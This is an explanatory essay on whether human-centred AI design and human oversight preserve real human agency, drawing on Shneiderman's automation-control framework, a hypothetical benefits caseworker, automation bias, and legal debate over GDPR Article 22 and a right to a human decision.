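# Does human-centred AI design preserve human agency, or only the appearance of control?

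## What do human-centred design, agency and control mean?

Human-centred AI is an approach to design that aims to increase what people can do and keep them in control, rather than replace them. It belongs to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and began largely as an objection to treating full automation as the natural goal of engineering. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) credits Xu (2019) and Ben Shneiderman (2020) with the first systematic versions.

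In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argued that designers had wrongly assumed that more automation must mean less human control, and proposed that they seek a high level of both. One of his examples is the mobile phone camera, which sets the aperture and focus, compensates for shaking hands, and shows a preview of the picture. The owner chooses what to photograph and when. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person standing behind it, she can move the focus by touching the person on the screen. Few people would say that all this automation has taken away her control of the picture.

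Public policy contains the same promise, but often for very different systems. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list "human agency and oversight" among seven requirements, meaning that AI systems should help people make informed decisions and that people should oversee the systems. Such a system may score loan applicants or recommend who keeps a welfare payment, and the person in charge of it is usually an employee who checks its output. Critics reply that this employee often lacks the time, information or authority to judge for herself, so her control is only nominal. Whether they are right depends on what we mean by agency and control, and on whose agency we mean.

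### Agency, autonomy and control

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out a standard view, which owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. This view explains action in terms of intentional action, and closely connects acting intentionally with acting for a reason. If a woman turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, she does both things, but only the first intentionally. Some opponents of the view hold that people can start an action for no reason at all. Even so, it would be odd to defend human control over AI by arguing that officials should decide for no reason.

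For the purposes of AI, agency is the capacity to act for one's own reasons and thereby affect what happens. A person can do either without the other. An official whose manager reverses all her rejections overnight has her own reasons but changes nothing. An official who clicks "approve" on a recommendation to stop someone's payment, just to clear her queue before lunch, does affect what happens, but her reason has nothing to do with the payment. If she never looked at what the recommendation was, she stopped the payment unintentionally, as someone who turns on a light might alert a burglar without knowing he is there.

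Autonomy means governing oneself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) it is the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, and that do not come from manipulation. It differs from freedom, which concerns whether a person can do what she wants, whereas autonomy concerns whether the wanting is hers. Someone may choose every video she watches and still have less autonomy than she thinks, if the recommendations have spent a year shaping her taste. The same entry separates a basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that few people may ever reach. That matters for fairness to designers: no product will make its users ideally autonomous, and a critic needs to show that it leaves them worse placed to govern themselves. (Engineers also speak of the "autonomy" of machines, by which they mean that a system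 acts without human input. "Automation" is the less confusing word.)

Design researchers have not kept these ideas separate. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers on human agency or autonomy from 1990 to 2022 and found explicit definitions in only 58. Some papers were about carrying out a task oneself, some about making the decision, and others about whether the result fitted the person's values, whoever brought it about. Eighty papers dealt only with what people could materially do or influence, and 46 only with how it felt to them. This division matters because the feeling of causing and controlling an outcome, which psychologists call the sense of agency, can differ from actual control. A study that finds a stronger sense of agency has therefore not necessarily found more control. In some of the reviewed cases,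 users' gains were mainly in how they felt, while the organisation gained material results, such as better work.

Control here means the power to bring about or prevent an outcome based on what one knows. It is nominal when it exists in the rules or the interface but makes no reasoned difference to outcomes. An official who rejects every tenth recommendation at random changes many outcomes, but her control is still nominal because she has no reason for rejecting those recommendations in particular. The opposite term in the literature is meaningful human control, which is control that satisfies stated conditions such as understanding, influence and responsiveness to human reasons. Researchers disagree about which conditions to include.

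### Oversight, in the loop and on the loop

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. A person in this role is called an overseer, and a decision by the overseer that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override.

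Oversight comes in two main arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An old ten-level scale of automation by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, which Shneiderman reprints to criticise it, shows the difference between them. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six it allows the human a limited time to veto, and at level seven it acts first and informs her afterwards. If the human does nothing, nothing happens at level five, but the system goes ahead from level six upwards. A distracted overseer therefore lets everything through when she is on the loop, but holds everything up when she is in it, unless she has got used to approving outputs without checking them.

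People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide to the European requirement, describes the human in the loop as a capability to intervene in every decision, which a person could have for years without using. A person on the loop can be unable to intervene simply because the system acts too fast. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, which would make the trader's authority over them meaningless.

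### Three people whose agency is at stake

In a sentence that PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces, the expert group behind the European guidelines says AI should support "the user's agency" and "allow for human oversight". These two aims need not concern the same person. A user pursues her own goal with a tool, as the photographer does. An overseer checks outputs that serve somebody else's goal, normally her employer's. The person decided about, such as a claimant, patient, defendant or worker, may never see the system. One person can hold two of these positions at once, but a design that is good for one position can be bad for another.

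A design can serve its user well and still fail the people the user makes decisions about. For example, a recruiter with a well-made tool for searching job applications can move a slider, see the ranking change at once, and undo anything she does. But an applicant who drops off the list when she moves the slider cannot find out which setting removed him or respond to it.

A second example adapts one of Shneiderman's. Hospitals give some patients a pump with a trigger that releases pain medicine, and the pump locks for six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. In Shneiderman's preferred version, staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, and patients can find out why the limits exist. If the staff could also lower the doses remotely and nobody told the patients, the staff would gain power, while the patients, the only people who know how much pain they are in, would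 have less control than they thought.

People affected by a system can also have agency when its overseer has no control. For example, a bank might require an employee to sign every loan refusal its system produces, but forbid her to change any of them. Refused applicants still have a real chance to act on their own behalf if they can take their case to an independent panel that hears them and can order the loan.

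Of these three people, the law on automated decisions is most concerned with the person the decision is about. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, calls human oversight a fundamental safeguard against inappropriate machine judgments about people, and finds that the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act both fall short on the quality of that oversight. If oversight is such a safeguard, the overseer's agency matters chiefly as a means of protecting the person who bears the result. An office could then treat its overseers well, give them pleasant software and a feeling of being in charge, and still fail to protect the people it makes decisions about.

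### A caseworker in a benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office pays a monthly housing allowance to several thousand people. Every month a system compares what the claimants have declared with tax and employer records, and recommends stopping or continuing each payment. A caseworker goes through the recommendations one at a time. Her screen shows the claimant's name and case number, the amount, the word "stop" or "continue", the system's confidence score, and one line of explanation, such as "declared income does not match employer record". Two buttons underneath let her approve or reject the recommendation. The claimant's letters and payslips are in a separate archive, which she can open.

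Under the office's rules, no recommendation takes effect until she clicks to approve it. She may reject any recommendation. If she rejects a "stop", the payment continues, and if she rejects a "continue", it stops. Before she clicks, she may open the archive, phone the claimant or ask for documents. She must write down her reason for rejecting a recommendation, but not for approving one. The claimant can appeal afterwards. The rules don't set how many cases she should finish in a day, and they don't cover how her manager regards caseworkers who reject often.

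One claimant is a cleaner whose employer paid her December wages a few days early, in November. The employer's record for November therefore shows two months' wages, twice the income she declared. The system recommends "stop", with high confidence. Anyone who looked at the two payslips would see what had happened. The EDPS gives conflicting income records as an example of when a welfare system should alert a human operator and, if necessary, hand the case over. The system in this office has no such feature, so the cleaner's case looks like all the others on the screen.

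The caseworker is the human in the loop and the overseer, and the cleaner is the person the decision is about. Nobody in the office is a user in the way the photographer is, because the system doesn't help the caseworker achieve any goal of her own beyond getting through her work. This is one reason to be careful about applying conclusions about cameras to benefit decisions.

### Is a final say enough?

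There is a good case that the caseworker's final say keeps human agency intact. A payment stops only if she decides it should, and she can decide otherwise for any reason she is willing to write down. The system gives her advice, and people can take advice and still be agents. A doctor who acts on a laboratory report has still made the decision to treat. Relying on an adviser with a good record can itself be a reasoned choice, and probably a better one than working through several thousand files by hand and making one's own mistakes. She also doesn't have to act in seconds, as the trader does. Shneiderman considers it a saving grace of many medical, legal and financial applications that users may have time to reflect on a recommendation, consult colleagues and probe further. There is also a person who can answer for it when something goes wrong.

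The opposing position is that having the final say gives a person no real control unless they also have time, information and authority. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process has in effect become automated, even if a person gives the final approval. It cites HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort people by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Much is also decided before the caseworker sees anything. Somebody chose to compare incomes month by month rather than over the year, and that choice caused the cleaner's trouble, but the caseworker's screen does not show it.

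Overseers can also lack authority. When the British exam regulator Ofqual standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS adds that even an overseer with the formal power to refuse may hesitate to use it, for fear of what will follow if the system turns out to have been right. Its later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes questions for EU institutions about whether overseers have realistic time for each review, can see the reasoning behind an output, and can halt the system without reprisal.

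Critics also point to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong or incomplete. A person may act on wrong advice, as when the caseworker stops the cleaner's payment with the payslips open in front of her. A person may also miss what the system missed, as when the caseworker continues a payment although a letter on file reports that the claimant has moved away. Experiments can test how strong this tendency is, and in whom.

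The two positions are closer than they sound. Defenders of the final say would not defend an arrangement in which a bank employee may not change a refusal, and critics do not think that taking advice destroys agency. Shneiderman wants systems that people can understand, predict and control, which requires much more than the option to reject a recommendation. The two sides disagree about the cleaner's case. Defenders think it is enough that the caseworker was free to open the archive. Critics ask whether she would have opened it in that office, with that many cases waiting. Her approval rate cannot settle this, because a caseworker who approves 98 recommendations in 100 may be checking carefully and using a very accurate system, or may be approving carelessly regardless of how accurate the system is.

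## How is design supposed to keep people in control?

If a caseworker approves recommendations without opening the archive, a designer's first instinct is to change her screen. If it showed the two payslips next to the word "stop", she might well notice that the cleaner's employer had paid the cleaner early. Ben Shneiderman has argued for such remedies for decades. In early 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that would act without being asked, based on information about their users' interests. Shneiderman (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, recalls arguing instead for software that people understand and control. His 2020 paper made the general claim that a good design can hand more work to the machine without taking control away from the person.

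### One line or two dimensions

He was arguing against a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which studied how people remotely operate undersea vehicles to search for and recover objects. At level one the computer gives no help. At level two it lists all the options, at three it narrows them to a few, and at four it recommends one. Levels five to seven cover the change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. At level eight the computer reports what it has done only if the person asks, at nine only if it decides to, and at ten it acts without regard to the person. Each level gives the computer something that the level below left to the person, so a designer using the scale has to pick a point on a single line, where more automation means less human control.

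Shneiderman calls the list "mind-limiting" and admits that he repeated its one-dimensional thinking in his own textbook. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split automation into four types: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each type has its own level of automation, so a hospital could let software analyse every X-ray and leave the choice of treatment entirely to the doctor.

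Shneiderman accepts that this refines the scale, but he thinks it still implied that full automation is the goal. That seems a little unfair, because Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they counted complacency and loss of skill as reasons to hold back. But he is right that they still place each function on a single line from manual to automatic. The engineering society SAE also ranks vehicles on a single line, from level 0, where the human does all the driving, to level 5, where the car does, and *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) still describes this ranking as widely adopted.

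Shneiderman instead draws human control and automation as two separate axes, so a design can be high on both, low on both, or high on only one.

### Four quadrants and two danger zones

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Piano playing, cycling, baking | Phone cameras |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

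Shneiderman accepts automatic airbags, which have to open before anyone could decide to open them, provided that the makers design them with extreme care, test them extensively and monitor them in use. He does not want to automate piano playing, since people play partly for the pleasure of getting better at it. He recommends the top right quadrant, which combines high automation with high human control, for complex and poorly understood tasks in changing conditions, and says that it is often, but not always, the right goal. Some later accounts omit this qualification. *Human-controllable AI*, for instance, treats high autonomy with low human control as problematic, even though airbags fit that description.

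The danger zones lie at the extremes of the two axes. Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX that depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail. Pilots could hardly take control back from a system they did not know about, since the manual did not mention it and they had no training in switching to manual control. Two of these aircraft crashed. He also cites the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated a fatal 2016 Tesla crash and warned against automating things merely "because we can".

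Shneiderman's framework also calls for protection against excessive human control. His examples include ignition locks that require a breath test, which stop drunk people from driving, and railway systems that stop drivers from speeding round curves. On a jet, the pilot can engage the reverse thrusters only after a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman regards deadly "human mistakes" as failures of design, so he does not think that more human control is always better.

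### A pain pump in four versions

A pump that gives hospital patients pain medicine could be designed to fit any of the four quadrants. With low automation and low control, it is a morphine drip that delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. With more automation but little control, it varies the dose by time of day, activity and readings from body sensors. Shneiderman points out that these sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels.

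With high control and low automation, the patient squeezes a trigger to set the size, frequency and total amount of her doses, limited by the lock between doses and a cap on the total over one to four hours. He prefers the version with high control and high automation, which also has the control centre. In that version, she still squeezes the trigger when she wants more, but sensors and machine learning select a suitable dose from data about her and her illness.

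The patient may have less control in the last version than in the one before it, because the machine now determines the dose. But she may have gained control over her pain, if the machine's doses relieve it more reliably than her own guesses did. Similarly, the camera's owner no longer sets the aperture but gets more of the pictures she wants. Whether control is "high" therefore depends on what the person is meant to control.

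Shneiderman comes close to saying this himself in an interview in The Next Web (2022), where he spoke of combining high automation for some tasks with "high levels of human control for creative and personal preference tasks". This is a division of labour, similar to the 2000 model. For any single choice, such as the dose or the aperture, either the person makes it or the machine does, unless she can see what the machine chose and correct it. His claim is therefore less revolutionary than it sounds, but it is still good advice, since a machine that takes over only the choices its user doesn't care about can leave her more time for the ones she does care about.

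### What the interface gives the user

Much then depends on whether the user can tell the machine what she wants and notice when it does something else. Shneiderman proposes six rules for making this possible, which he calls the Prometheus Principles. They build on older guidelines for direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects, for example by dragging a file onto a picture of a bin.

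- Consistent interfaces let her form, express and revise an intention. Once she has learned what a control does she can rely on it, and she can change her mind, for instance by stopping the dishwasher to put in another plate.
- A continuous display of the relevant objects and actions lets her see how things stand before she acts. A thermostat shows the temperature of the room as well as the setting.
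- Rapid, incremental and reversible actions let her experiment, because she can take a small step and undo it if she dislikes the result.
- Informative feedback tells her that the machine has registered what she did. When she presses the button for a lift, the button lights up.
- Progress indicators tell her whether anything is happening and how long it may take, like the floor numbers above the lift door.
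- Completion reports tell her that the job is finished, so that she can stop paying attention to it.

Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, applies the same ideas to chatbots. He would let people begin with a request in ordinary language and then refine it on a panel of buttons, menus and sliders. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users do not know about. People choose more easily when they can see the options instead of having to remember them.

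The note also reports an objection from Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information. When Shneiderman told him that AI is just a tool, Shah replied that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what users believe they know and weaken their motivation to learn. He suggested a design competition to find a search interface that is measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box. His objection matters for control as well, because a slider that sets the tone and length of an answer doesn't help the user judge whether the answer is true.

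### Do the examples carry over to decisions about other people?

Someone who turns up a thermostat wants a warmer room. She will soon feel whether it is warmer, and she can turn the dial again if it isn't. She is also the authority on whether the room is warm enough. Lifts and cameras work in much the same way, because the passenger knows which floor she wants and the photographer can look at the picture.

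The caseworker is in a different position because whether the cleaner should keep her housing allowance does not depend on what the caseworker would like. The screen could satisfy all six principles without helping the caseworker decide correctly. It could show the case clearly, confirm each click with a green tick, display "84 of 120 cases done", report when she has finished, and let her undo any decision until midnight. All this feedback is about her clicks rather than the cleaner's wages.

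Feedback on the decision itself arrives late, if at all. The cleaner may appeal, but by then she may already have missed her rent, and restoring the payment will not undo that. If she doesn't appeal, her silence looks the same as agreement. A claimant whose payment continues by mistake is unlikely to complain. Predictions are even harder to check. When a parole board refuses to release a prisoner who would never have offended again, nobody finds out, because he had no chance to show it.

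The work also differs, because the photographer acts and the camera helps her, whereas an overseer mostly waits for the machine and then reacts. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs whose holders had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Barak-Medina, in *Designing AI Systems that Preserve and Promote Human Creative Agency*, adds that high stakes make people more willing to defer. A gamer may refuse AI help because it spoils the game, but most physicians would hand a diagnosis to a system if they had good evidence that it was better than they were. This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but it suggests that people least want control in the decisions where the law is most intended to give it to them.

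Some older experimental evidence also suggests that human and machine contributions don't simply add up. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared different ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer. When the two generated options jointly, performance was worse than when either did it alone. The task didn't involve judging people, and modern systems are very different, so the result is only a warning. But generating options for what to do about a case is much closer to a caseworker's job than pressing a shutter is.

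Shneiderman meant his argument to extend beyond cameras. His 2021 essay names mortgage, hiring and parole decisions as areas where putting machine autonomy first makes hidden bias more dangerous. He asks for systems that explain their decisions, so that people can understand them and seek redress if they seem wrong or unfair. This would help the cleaner, but only after the decision. He does say that "alert" decision makers in medicine, law or finance may have time to reflect before they decide, but relying on this means assuming that they are alert.

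His principles can still help in the benefits office. Displaying the relevant objects there would mean showing the evidence, with the payslips side by side and the mismatch marked, instead of a verdict and a confidence score. The caseworker could then see the mistake in time. So the argument applies where evidence of an error already exists and a screen can show it, but not to the parole board, because the facts that would prove its prediction wrong lie in the future.

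*Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) extends the framework to schools without discussing this limit. It would have teachers use as much automation as they like while keeping control of consequential decisions. That is a sensible rule for planning lessons, but when the decision is a pupil's grade, the pupil suffers from any mistake, so the teacher is more like the caseworker than the photographer. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a set of replies to the 2021 essay, three academics proposed that designers involve everyone with a stake in a system, not only its users, and that regulators take account of people with little or no voice.

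### Records, managers and outside inspectors

Shneiderman's proposals go beyond the interface. The 2020 paper is subtitled "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy", and he assigns each word to a different group. Engineers make a system reliable by testing it, checking its data for bias and keeping audit trails, which he compares to the flight recorders that have made aviation safer. Managers make it safe through what he calls a safety culture, in which they review near misses, publish failures and invite staff to report problems. Outside bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers make it trustworthy through independent oversight.

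These demands answer part of the objection about feedback. An audit trail in the benefits office might show that "stop" recommendations jump whenever employers pay December wages early, and that most claimants who appeal against them win. No caseworker could learn this from her own queue. But the resulting control belongs to whoever reads the records and has the power to change the system, and the caseworker may go on approving recommendations as before. A record of successful appeals also leaves out the claimants who gave up.

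### What the framework leaves unsolved

Shneiderman wrote in 2020 that researchers still had to develop objective measures of control and autonomy for different tasks. Without them, a product's place on the chart is largely a matter of opinion. He praises spell-checking as automation carefully designed to preserve user control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that calls his model revolutionary, lists a word processor with a spell-checker as low in both automation and control. With this much room for disagreement, a vendor can easily rate its own product high in both.

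Researchers have begun to fill this gap. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls Shneiderman's framework "programmatic" and offers an account of how high automation and high control could coexist. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies partly automated cars. It combines driving data with questionnaires and interviews, because the existing literature lacked methods for directly evaluating whether such systems support meaningful human control. One of the designs studied gives the driver full authority as soon as she applies force to the steering wheel. The study covers only the driver, who can see where the car is going, though it acknowledges that manufacturers and regulators may share control.

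The other difficulties Shneiderman admits are deskilling, meaning that people lose skills they may need when the automation fails, and staying vigilant when there is less and less to do. Vigilance is a particular problem for his framework because the top right quadrant depends on a person noticing when the machine goes wrong, and the better the machine works, the less practice she gets at noticing. He lists both as open questions and does not claim that his principles solve them.

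### AI agents and the return of the single line

Work on AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little human input, has brought back the single scale from human control to machine autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They agree with Shneiderman that designers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent can still stop and ask. But as autonomy rises through their levels, the user moves from doing the work to watching it, so more autonomy still means less human control. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cites an argument by Mitchell and colleagues that risks to people rise steadily with an agent's autonomy, and that semi-autonomous arrangements with real human oversight offer a better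 balance of risk and benefit. On this view, designers should aim for the middle rather than Shneiderman's top right corner, where human control and automation are both high.

One recent finding supports Shneiderman's view. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared agents that needed approval at every step, agents that acted entirely alone, and agents that handed the decision back only when they detected a privacy risk. People using the third kind reported more control than people who approved every step, although they had less direct oversight, which is the opposite of what the single line would predict. However, this finding concerns perceived control, and the paper warns that perceived control is not enough because users must also be able to exercise it. Users also depend on the agent to detect risks, because they can't make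 decisions about the ones it misses.

Who starts the delegation may also matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, cites earlier work by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control when they handed over a task themselves than when the system offered to take it. General-purpose agents often decide for themselves when to act, which Maes favoured and Shneiderman opposed in 1997.

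*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice over whether to use something an AI has made does not in itself give a person control over what it does. A camera shows its user the picture before she presses the button. By contrast, someone who asks an agent for a script to tidy her files, skims it and runs it has decided to run the script, but she may not have decided which files it would delete.

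## Why do ethics and law want a person to decide?

A caseworker who approves a recommendation without reading it puts the cleaner's rent at risk without the cleaner's agreement, whereas someone who runs an agent's script unread mostly risks her own files. The moral arguments for human decisions therefore start from the person affected by the decision. The main ones are based on individual justice, dignity and accountability, and they don't all imply the same duties for the official.

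### Individual justice

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) uses "individual justice" to mean assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice.

The argument assumes that the state owes each claimant a decision about her own case, not about people like her. It also assumes that any rule, whether an official wrote it or a machine learned it from past cases, covers only certain features, and that eventually there will be a case in which something else matters. Nobody who built the office's system thought of employers who pay December wages in November. A person looking at the payslips can see that the date matters, even though no rule requires her to check it.

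If the office averaged income over two months, the cleaner's case would go through without anyone's help. But the new rule would still go wrong when one claimant received a year of back pay, or another sold her late mother's furniture. The office can patch the rule each time, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

Binns himself raises the harder problem of reconciling individual justice with consistency and non-discrimination. Two caseworkers who each judge on the merits may treat two cleaners with identical payslips differently, perhaps partly because of the cleaners' surnames. He also warns that human judgement may be unevenly applied. Suppose the office sends only low-confidence recommendations to its most experienced caseworker. The system's recommendation about the cleaner had high confidence, so her case would never reach that caseworker. People whose recommendations were wrong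 but high-confidence would get the least individual attention.

Some critics object to prediction even when it is accurate. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts algorithms, whose authority comes from knowledge about populations, with a legal tradition of carefully evaluating the individual. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, argues that tools such as COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, would infringe a right to treatment as an individual even if they were fair and accurate. On this view, how similar people later behaved is the wrong kind of reason to punish someone. That may well be right, but the objection applies equally to a judge who looks up reoffending rates in a printed table, so replacing the software with a person who reasons in the same way would not help.

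### Dignity

Defenders of the dignity argument hold that respect for a person requires an answer from someone who can grasp what is at stake for her, and that software does not grasp it. If the cleaner loses her housing allowance, she could lose her home. Anyone who has worried about rent can understand that, but the system registers only a mismatch between two numbers. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) make a related point against replacing flawed human decision makers with machines. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out.

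The best objection comes from Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he doubts that people feel more respected by a human decision maker than by a machine. In a welfare office or criminal court that handles cases in bulk, a powerful stranger goes through people's failings, perhaps in public, and may rank them in a hurry or simply dislike them. A machine is at least impersonal. Cary Coglianese adds in *A Right to a Better Decision*, his review of the article for The Regulatory Review, that customers seem quite happy with eBay's fully automated system for settling disputes.

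However, eBay disputes are usually about parcels, and someone who would rather not discuss a parcel with a stranger may feel differently about an eviction. Huq's objection also depends on comparing the machine with a hurried or hostile official, whereas the dignity argument requires an attentive one. But he is right that having a person decide does not guarantee dignity, since a caseworker can click "approve" on the cleaner's name, between two other names, without understanding anything about her life.

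### Accountability

People who exercise power over others owe them reasons, and someone should have to answer for the decision if the reasons are bad. Software can produce a reason, but nobody can cross-examine or discipline it. So, the argument goes, a person has to make the decision.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada that shows how much this requires of the person. The state wanted to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would use the hearing transcript and documents to recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and would supply its own analysis. A human referee who agreed would sign and issue the ruling. If she disagreed, she would revise the document and the department would investigate the discrepancy. She can hardly read a hearing transcript in five minutes, so she would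 often sign reasons she had no chance to test. If a claimant asked her to explain them, she might only be able to repeat them. She would also have a small incentive to agree, because disagreeing would lead to an investigation.

Huq points out that human officials often give no reasons either. The US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explanation, police stop people in the street without justifying it, and legislatures pass laws that contain no argument. This mainly shows that governments already fall short, which seems a poor reason to let them fall further. A better objection is that the person who answers for a decision need not be the person who made it. The head of the benefits office chose, or at least accepted, the month-by-month comparison of incomes. She can explain and change it, which the caseworker cannot. The caseworker's signature may even make it harder to hold her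 manager to account, because he or she can say that a trained employee approved the decision.

### Huq's case against a general right

Huq's wider argument is about decisions by the state, especially those it makes in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as welfare, bail and sentencing decisions. He first argues that human and machine decisions can't be cleanly separated, because people choose the data, the target and the threshold for every machine decision. Someone who claims a right to a human decision is therefore asking for a person to be involved at a particular moment, usually after the machine has produced its result. Huq then considers whether such a right could be justified by the accuracy of decisions, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, or wider effects on society. He finds that none of these supports a general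 right.

The most important counterexample Huq addresses comes from Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq does not deny that the person helped, but he argues that a legal right has to be judged by all the decisions it affects, because reviewers who correct some errors also introduce others. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which worked much like a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, in some places almost doubling, and some studies also found wider racial gaps. When probation officers overrode risk assessment scores, they made the predictions less accurate.

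This is good evidence against assuming that human review improves decisions, but weaker evidence about Taylor or the cleaner. A judge who departs from a guideline, or a probation officer who raises a score, is often weighing the same sort of information differently, whereas whoever reviews the cleaner's case has two payslips that settle the question. A narrower right to have a person consider evidence that the system did not take into account might work well even if general discretion works badly.

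Instead of a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a system is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the people to whom it gives an 80 per cent chance of being ineligible really are ineligible. The cleaner could be among the other 20 per cent, so she would still need a way to say that the system was wrong about her. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for the system as a whole.

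Huq also would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where a decision calls for an ethical or otherwise moral judgement. The second limit may restore much of the case for human decisions that he has argued against. When two income figures differ, for example, the office has to decide whether to cut off someone's rent money while it finds out why, and that decision is partly moral even though the difference itself is a matter of fact.

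### Judgement or mere presence?

Individual justice needs a person who exercises judgement. That person must look at the case, notice what the system left out and be able to act on it, preferably before someone loses a payment.

Accountability requires human judgement only for some purposes. If the cleaner wants to know why she lost her allowance, she should hear the reasons that actually produced the decision, and an official who never considered the case can't vouch for them. If she wants compensation or someone's resignation, it is enough for an official to be responsible for the decision, even if that official never saw her file.

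Of the arguments for having a person decide, dignity comes closest to requiring only that a person be present. If an official sits down with the cleaner, listens to her, and explains a decision he cannot change, he gives her something she would not get from a letter. Most people would rather hear bad news from a doctor than read it on a screen. But the official has to be honest about his role. If he lets her plead with him as though he could change the decision, he treats her worse than if he had sent a letter.

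A caseworker who approves a decision without looking at it meets none of these demands, except perhaps the demand for a named person. An organisation can therefore fully obey a law that only requires a human somewhere in the process without achieving what the moral arguments were for.

### GDPR Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known legal version of the demand that a person decide is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) read this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

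There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave such a decision to a machine if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, she must at least be able to have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. When a national law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards. She also has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

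If the benefits office were in the EU, much would depend on the word "solely" in Article 22. If the caseworker's click counted as human involvement, the article would not cover the cleaner's case and she would lose its special protections, though she could still use the ordinary appeal. She would then be worse off with an employee who checks nothing than if the office had openly let the machine decide.

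American law has so far taken only scattered steps in the same direction. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* said that people should be able to choose a human alternative "where appropriate". Huq reports that the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. That wording has the same weakness, since a judge can follow the score every time and still attribute the decision to other factors.

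### How regulators and courts answered the token human

The Article 29 Working Party, in which Europe's data protection authorities worked together until 2018, warned in its guidance on automated decisions that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidance, oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Zwenne (2022), in lecture slides on profiling, quotes the guidance's example of involvement that counts, in which a person reviews what is in effect the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. For the caseworker, those other factors are in the archive. Under the guidance, it matters whether she considers them as well as whether the office lets her open the file.

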